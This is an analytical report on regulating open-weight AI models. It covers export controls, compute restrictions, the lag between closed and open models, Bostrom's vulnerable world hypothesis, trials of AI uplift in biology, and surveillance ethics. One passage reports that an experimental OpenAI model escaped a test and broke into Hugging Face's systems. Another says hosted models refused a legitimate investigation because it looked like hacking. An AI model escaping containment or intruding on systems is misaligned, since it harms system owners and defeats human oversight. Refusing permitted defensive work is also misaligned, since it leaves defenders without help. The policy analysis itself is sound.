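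Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data makes sense for a careful developer who can identify that knowledge in advance and whose customers do not need it. It should stop most individuals, who have neither the missing material nor the means to train a model on it at length, but it would do less against a state or a large company, which has both. It also came too late for K3, and nothing requires the next developer to filter.

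### Published weights and the law

Governments could try to require such precautions or to keep the weights of dangerous models from circulating. American export law has so far mostly not restricted published weights, because the export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, according to National Law Review. When the government introduced licence requirements for the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, it therefore exempted open models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open model, so each larger open release would have loosened the rule for closed models.

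The 2025 rule covered models made by training an open model further, but only if the further training used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Fine-tuning an open model for a harmful purpose takes a minute fraction of that, so the rule would not have covered it, and the government rescinded the rule in May 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the practical reason for leaving open models out is that nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

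The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists further measures that US officials were reportedly discussing in July 2026: trade block-lists, security warnings and perhaps an executive order on open models themselves. SiliconANGLE reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several of these developers on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

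American technology companies objected within days. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) warned against "premature restrictions on open models" and argued that AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models society relies on. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes another letter, from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. That letter cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products.

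The signatories have money at stake, but their argument about testing should still be judged on its merits. It is strong for ordinary software, where a researcher reports a flaw and the maintainers send everyone a repaired version. It is weaker for dangerous abilities in a model, because a researcher who finds that K3 can help with a new kind of attack can warn people but can't remove that ability from copies already downloaded. Openness helps defenders in another way. The Atlantic Council recounts how an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, hosted models blocked the work because it looked like hacking, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

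Few people in this dispute want to ban every open model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to SiliconANGLE. The harder problem is how a government could act against the dangerous ones. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

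The first difficulty is deciding what a ban on Chinese models would cover. Atlantic Council asks how it would treat an American firm that runs one on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. These cases are common. According to National Law Review, developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times by mid-2026, and about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on them. A ban that excluded derivatives would be easy to evade, but including them would require officials to prove where a model came from after several other developers had retrained and renamed it.

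American courts might also intervene. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint requires a small number of companies that the government can find and compel to comply. There is none once thousands of people have copied the file, but there are earlier ones in training, which takes a great many chips, and in the developer's decision to publish. Hosting is another, because a model with trillions of parameters will not run on an ordinary computer, so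 most users will rely on a company with a data centre. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, also identifies the firms that provide access to models as often the best placed to act.

Rules could require hosting companies to check who their customers are and to run filters over open models, much as developers of closed models do. This would restore some of the protection lost when a model is published. It would not affect groups that own enough hardware to run the model privately, which are the same well-funded groups that filtering fails to stop.

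An outright ban could make the remaining users harder to monitor. An American company that hosts K3 keeps records, takes payments and has to answer court orders. If the law forbade this hosting, the company's honest customers would switch to something else, and the rest would move to foreign hosts or private copies that nobody monitors. In the earlier arithmetic about holders, a ban might cut the number of people with access from a thousand to a hundred, but the hundred would include most of the malicious ones, since they have the least reason to obey.

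It is uncertain how much use a ban displaces. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US order of June 2026 against two hosted Anthropic models, and advertised it as free of borders. But a company cannot train a model in a day, so the order affected at most the advertising and perhaps the release date. The argument also assumes that the authorities monitor hosted use. If they do not, they lose very little visibility through a ban, which may still keep the model from people who would have misused it on impulse.

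### China's draft export rules

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government, unlike Washington, can stop them before publication. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry, which justified the controls by saying that non-state actors or malicious entities could use these systems to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. ChinaTalk's analysts think the controls on leading models have more to do with protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property.

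The draft would ban some exports completely. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes among these any AI that generates and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure. Leading general-purpose models would need a licence. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
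- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised public evaluation.

These are poor measures of danger. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the limit on operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four, including K3, had passed two trillion parameters, but a developer can avoid that limit by building a smaller model. Z.ai says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The ranking criterion could cover almost any model, because the draft names no ranking body and counts popularity and training efficiency as well as ability.

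The draft exempts technology that is already public, so K3 remains available whatever happens to the draft. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The commerce ministry has promised "automatic licensing" for later open releases. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that technology exports have no procedure for automatic licences yet, and that the equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days. Colville expects the ministries to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but adds that they would gain the power to delay or block one later. Companies already have to register such exports. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had completed registration by 22 October, less than a week after the announcement.

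The draft controls only the transfer of the technology itself, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The US order of June 2026 did the opposite, restricting access to hosted models while published weights needed no licence. If misuse is the main worry, China's approach is better, because a company can monitor the customers of a hosted model and cut them off. But a licence to publish weights protects people only if an official finds out what the model can do before the weights are published. Colville translates the ministry's description of the automatic procedure as "immediate reporting and export", which would leave little time for testing.

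Moonshot must have decided to filter K3.1 Pro well before announcing it, because the filtering had to happen before training. The announcement's timing, about a week after the draft appeared, therefore doesn't show that Moonshot filtered the model to satisfy the government. The public comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, Akin said that the list of controlled technologies and the activities that companies must register were unsettled.

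### Slowing down the next model

A government can also delay an open-weight model by denying its developer the computers to train it. Since 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department has required licences from certain data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing these services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

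Chip restrictions and measures against distillation could greatly slow Chinese AI developers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot rents the computers it trains on, mostly from foreign providers. People who know the company told reporters that if it lost all of this capacity, the gap between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or more, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.ai had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, which one of its insiders blamed partly on American companies' measures against distillation.

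This kind of control is easier to enforce than a ban on files because large data centres are hard to hide and depend on chips from very few suppliers. But it delays harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and hinders developers who filter their training data as much as those who do not. It also has no effect on open-weight developers outside China, such as Meta and the French company Mistral.

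The pressure may not last, either. Moonshot is looking for computers in Europe, and several Chinese developers are working with Huawei to train on its chips instead of American ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, the United States will have lost this chokepoint and given China a strong reason to build the replacement.

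### How much time there is to buy

Training controls delay dangerous open-weight models but do not prevent them. The value of these controls depends on how far open models already trail closed ones. AISI measured this gap for hacking by matching each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one from nearly seven months earlier, although AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

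Other estimates are similar. National Law Review reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026 and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the chip rule and the measures against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

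These averages may not apply to sudden advances. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether future open models will repeat them. A lag of four to seven months would have put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. 80,000 Hours, writing around the start of December, still expected China to need some months to match it. The lag for the advance that worried governments most was therefore already at or beyond the top of AISI's range.

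The lag measured at a model's release also understates how far behind the best open model usually is, because the lag grows until the next release. If only one company published strong models, each five months behind at release, and it released one every six months, the best open model would be eleven months behind just before each new release and eight months behind on average. If the company could release only once a year, the average would rise to eleven months. Cutting Moonshot's access to foreign computers might therefore add about three months to the average lag, and less in practice, since other developers would fill some of the gap.

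The value of a three-month delay depends on what defenders can finish in that time. They can find and fix many software flaws in a few months, although the fixes only help if people install them. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer. The delay also has to be renewed for every new generation of models, and a model's weights can't be recalled once they are public.

The lag between closed and open models might be enough protection by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the closed models were safe and the open ones dangerous, people would have about six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models, and that defenders would keep an advantage afterwards. This is persuasive where the outcome depends on who has the better AI, as it often does in computer security. As long as the lag stays constant, defenders using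 closed models will have newer AI than attackers using open ones.

It is less persuasive for harms that need only a certain level of ability. Suppose an open-weight model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. A government's better model might speed up the search for a vaccine, but it would not stop the release of the virus, and people would die before the vaccine reached them. A constant lag only postpones this kind of harm. A government would need lasting defences ready before the lag ran out, or a way to ensure that nobody ever published such a model.

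## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for coercion

An open-weight model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus would be an example of a more general danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible invention, and it cannot be put back once drawn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their results). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because people cannot see a ball's colour before they draw it.

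### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread it further. If the US government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Police could have confiscated some glass and batteries, but never all of them. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities,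 and that governments would have turned to informers, constant raids and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic version, because in the pessimistic one order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

This scenario is physically impossible, but nobody knew that in 1933. The difficulty of making a bomb was a fact of nature that people could not change, and they discovered it only after they had started looking.

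### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point have capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has by then sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5% of humanity.

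The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. Bostrom defines it by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

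Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks the evidence gives nobody good reason to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Label | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Easy nukes | Members of the apocalyptic residual, using something cheap and simple |
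| Type 2a | A "safe first strike", in which whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes serious retaliation | Powerful states, each afraid that the other will attack |
| Type 2b | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage for everyday reasons |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into another form of matter | Well-meaning people who misjudge a hidden risk |

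A malicious actor with an AGI fits the easy-nukes pattern best. A technology can fit this pattern by being very easy to use or very destructive. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, only one such team would have to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

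Bostrom also mentions AI among the technologies that might create the conditions for a safe first strike. He adds that a company or country racing to build superintelligence might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. Policing private citizens would not help with either problem.

### Four remedies, and a camera around every neck

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, one of which is to restrict technology. He thinks that a complete halt has no realistic chance of happening and would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones.

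Another option is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause such destruction, would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many of these people a future black ball would require. It might be one, or it might be thousands. Halving their number prevents devastation only if the number required is between half the present number and all of it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving helps in 5% to 10% of cases.

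The remaining two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing within states and effective global governance. Some technologies would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates.

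Bostrom illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, which he thinks might become possible, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of its economic output. With eight billion people, the bill would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

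Bostrom endorses much less than this, though critics often treat it as his proposal. He says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures because he thinks they are well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. The argument also supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns.

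His argument about timing is harder to keep within these limits. A laboratory's published result could become a recipe for mass destruction within days of somebody noticing how to misuse it, while a worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way. A government would also have to build it before having any evidence of the danger meant to justify it.

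### The arithmetic of many actors

The earlier calculation about the holders of a dangerous AI combined malice and competence in a single number. Separating them shows what different policies can change. Suppose that N independent actors have a dangerous technology, that each tries to cause mass destruction in a given year with probability p, and that each attempt succeeds with probability s. Each actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − ps, so the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is:

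1 − (1 − ps)^N

| Actors (N) | Yearly chance of trying (p) | Chance of success (s) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 1 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 5% |

All the inputs are invented, but the first three rows show why Bostrom worries about technologies that anyone can use. The risk in the last row is larger than it looks, because 5% a year compounds to about 39% over ten years.

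When ps is small, the risk depends almost entirely on the product Nps, the expected number of successful attacks per year. This product is 0.05 in the last row, so halving any of its three factors would roughly halve the risk. In the row above, it is 5, and halving one factor would reduce the risk only from 99% to 92%. Partial measures therefore achieve least when the technology is easiest to use, which is why Bostrom demands near-perfect policing for the worst cases.

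Policies differ in which factor they change. Licensing, keeping weights private and restricting chips all reduce N. Screening laboratory staff reduces p, as does deterrence, although the apocalyptic residual is by definition hard to deter. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data, developing vaccines and other defences, and controlling materials all reduce s. New US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, reported in *Science* and listed by Homeland Security News Wire in November 2026, aim to deter bioterrorism. Surveillance mostly reduces s by letting police interrupt an attempt, but it may also reduce p among people who fear arrest.

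The same formula can show how much less effective a ban on a downloadable model is when malicious holders ignore it. Suppose the ban cuts the number of holders by 90%, from 5,000 to 500, but 80% of the malicious ones keep their copies. The average p among holders then rises from 0.001 to 0.008. With s at 0.01, the yearly risk falls only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

The real value of p is hard to guess. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He answers that most people do not want to commit it, and that those who do seldom have the skills and resources to make a biological weapon. Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will remove this second obstacle by giving malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence they lack. In the formula, N and s would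 rise while p stayed the same.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones would not be. They might all use a method from the same AI model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method works for everybody and a 99% chance that it works for nobody. The average s is still 0.01, but with 5,000 actors the yearly risk falls from about 5% to about 1%. The expected number of successful attacks stays the same, because about five would succeed in a year when the method works. Defences that could cope with one attack at a time might then fail. If the method works either every year or never, the ten-year risk stays near 1% instead of climbing to 39%.

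Imitation can also make attacks depend on one another. Bostrom expects the first nuclear attack on a city to give other people the idea, which would raise p for everyone afterwards. It could also prompt governments to act, which would lower N or s. Neither effect changes the chance of the first attack, but the chance of a second one depends on which happens faster.

### Is destruction becoming easier?

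The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, which is the trend behind these worries. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, germs, poison or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than a loner could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors cause and pointed out that the heaviest weapons need large support teams.

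Bostrom's argument does not depend on individuals gradually becoming more powerful, since easy nukes would have arrived without any such trend. But Hanson's objection is good evidence against claims that the world is already moving towards that situation. Sandberg's remark about support teams suggests what would have to change. If an AI could do the work of a team of experts, one person might manage what used to take many.

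Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of this possibility in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that would normally block dangerous biology.

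The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a simple virus that carries a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The researchers stated each goal but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

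Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to support any conclusion. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a result just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped slightly, but it could also have lowered the success rate.

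With only nine successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit in the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large benefit for novices unlikely, at least with those models.

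The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including getting hold of materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together and avoiding detection. Real attackers would therefore probably succeed less often than the participants did, although a determined group might work for longer than eight weeks or recruit somebody with training. One of the trial's researchers, in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), points out that the trial covers only novices attempting laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. The post leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

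AI helps much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. The models alone often did better than the novices they were helping. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on a virology troubleshooting test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

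One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. If tacit knowledge explains the result, smarter models may not change it much.

A reanalysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests another cause. It found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them. In its comparison, a 2026 model got both right, and the accuracy of advice rose over the year. The trial's result may therefore be out of date. Nobody has repeated the trial with the much stronger models of late 2026, so how much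 those models would help is unknown.

Olvera makes a more reassuring argument in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. In Olvera's example, a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, so the whole project succeeds less than 1% of the time. Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the odds extremely low. But small improvements across all the steps also multiply. If AI raised each step's chance by a factor of 1.42, the trial's central estimate for a typical task, each step would work 71% of the time and the whole project about 9% of the time. The calculation also allows only one try per step. Someone who could make three independent attempts at each step would finish all seven about 39% of the time without any help from AI. Secrecy, money and scarce materials limit how often a real attacker can retry, and these obstacles may matter more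 than skill does. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills.

Even if AI greatly improved novices' wet lab skills, the overall danger might not rise in proportion. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double. Presumably they expected much of that risk to come from people who aren't novices.

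The evidence from mid-2025 thus counts against the view that AI had already made biological weapons easy. It is weak evidence about an AGI, which could by definition match the skilled people whose advice the novices lacked. METR's post recommends running new trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, but notes that this works only if developers can reverse a release. Developers cannot reverse an open-weight release.

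### When risk justifies coercing the innocent

Even if the danger is real and coercion would reduce it, Bostrom offers surprisingly little argument that coercion would be right. He predicts that once easily made nuclear weapons had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. But frightened people sometimes accept things that are wrong, so their support wouldn't show that the detentions were justified.

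A better argument starts from the ordinary principle that people may not expose others to grave danger for the sake of their own freedom or profit. But most people with access to a powerful AI would never hurt anyone. In the example with 5,000 actors, about five would try to cause mass destruction in a given year, and the other 4,995 would lose some freedom because of them. The law already restricts harmless people for this reason in milder cases. Someone who would handle explosives safely still needs a licence to buy them, because officials cannot tell in advance which buyers are careless or murderous.

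A licence for explosives seems fair because the burden is small compared with the harm it prevents. Preventive detention is much harder to defend. Bostrom mentions a policy of jailing anyone who has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. At the 1% threshold, this policy would jail 99 innocent people for each guilty one, which is close to the ratio he expects frightened voters to support. Because an identity check takes an innocent AI customer a few minutes while prison takes years of an innocent person's life, the same evidence could easily justify the check and not the prison sentence.

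Simple expected-value reasoning does not account for this difference. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion. If each of the 5,000 actors has a one in 100,000 chance of killing that many in a year, each accounts for 12,000 expected deaths, which would seem to justify doing almost anything to any of them. Even if the chance were one in a billion, each would still account for more than one expected death. Reasoning that justifies imprisoning somebody over a one in a billion chance would also justify imprisoning nearly everyone, because nobody can show that a person's chance of causing a catastrophe is lower than that.

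Ignoring very small probabilities is also unattractive. If a million people each had an independent one in a million chance of ending civilisation this year, ignoring every one of them would leave a 63% chance of disaster. It makes more sense to consider the combined risk when deciding whether to have a rule, and the burden on each person when deciding what the rule may demand. A rule can demand more when the risk has been measured than when it has been guessed, and nearly all of the numbers about AGI are guesses.

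Universal surveillance has one moral advantage over detention. It burdens everybody roughly equally and protects them too, and nobody has to go to prison for resembling a terrorist. Bostrom suggests that even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Many probably would, but that condition is demanding. Bostrom himself lists milder measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that buyers do not need their own machines. He warns that these cover only some of the possible black balls. Still, a government that has not tried them cannot honestly claim that universal surveillance is its only remaining option.

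### Objections to the surveillance state

Hanson worries that policy based on extreme, unlikely disasters may turn out badly, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For every extreme scenario that supports more government, someone can describe another that supports less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He also objects that Bostrom looked for unfamiliar benefits of governance but not for unfamiliar dangers. Bostrom could answer that he never claimed to give the overall balance, and that ignoring extreme cases is also risky. This is a reasonable defense of the paper, but a government that acted on the paper would still need to examine the dangers Bostrom left out.

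Another complaint is that the urn makes technology look more random than it is. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this when he modifies the urn so that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. He also notes that studying risks can spread dangerous information. A detailed map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation would be very useful to anyone who wanted to do it, so its makers would have to keep it secret, and secrecy fails in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario.

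Surveillance might also create the enemies it is supposed to catch. Ćirković names this danger after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule makes some of its victims hate humanity, oppressive policing would enlarge the apocalyptic residual, and governments would respond with more policing. In the formula, surveillance would lower s and raise p. With 5,000 actors and s at 0.01, doubling p would raise the yearly risk from about 5% to nearly 10%, and surveillance would have to cut s by more than half to reduce the risk. On Bostrom's view, changes in the size of the residual matter much less than this calculation implies, because nobody knows how many attackers a black ball would require. Ćirković's main illustration is also a work of fiction, so the size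 of the effect is unknown. But even a small effect would count against a system that was only slightly useful.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to the language of security. They argue that whoever claims to protect "humanity" also gets to decide who belongs to it and which emergency measures it needs. They fear that in practice this would be a global security elite acting within the existing hierarchy of states. They add that risks, unlike direct and looming threats, can be vague and distant, so emergency powers aimed at risks may spread and never end. They cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where this thinking leads. Ćirković considers this a misunderstanding, since Bostrom's measures grow only in proportion to the threat.

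Ćirković is right about what Bostrom wrote, but the political worry remains. Somebody has to judge how large the threat is, and the officials who run a surveillance system would have an interest in judging it large. Bostrom's limit to acts that nearly everybody condemns would help only if those officials followed it.

The most serious objection, which Bostrom acknowledges, is that such a system could produce a permanent tyranny. A despot with complete surveillance could prevent any rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology would have no outside rivals to show people a better way of living. He also imagines rulers with AI police and robot workers, who could kill much of their population without facing a revolt or an economic collapse. State ownership of the leading AI companies would raise a similar fear on a smaller scale.

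Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent groups had to approve each use and officials saw only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one from starting in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against mass destruction.

The first reply gives the designers a hard task, because a government strong enough to monitor everyone may also be strong enough to replace the groups meant to restrain it. The second depends on who builds the system. The third can be put in numbers, though again they are only illustrative. Suppose that surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but add a 4% chance of permanent tyranny. Surveillance would then be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than twice as bad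 as devastation. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well below extinction, at a level from which humanity might recover within a few generations, so permanent tyranny could easily be more than twice as bad. The comparison would favour surveillance much more if the danger were human extinction. People who want to justify the most extreme controls therefore need to show that the most extreme disasters are likely, not just that AI could help someone cause a terrible one.

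## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was a much narrower form of coercion than anything Bostrom describes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Officials feared that malicious customers would get past the company's safeguards, but did not accuse the company itself of malice. They acted without a law written for the purpose.

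### The executive order and the launch

Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would use the test to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury and other agencies would design the framework, through which developers could give the government such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

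Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not at public release, as press reports assumed. The order does not define these partners, and they could in principle keep the model to themselves indefinitely. A more basic gap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that a developer can decline to take part.

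Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. These users needed a model that would find flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them.

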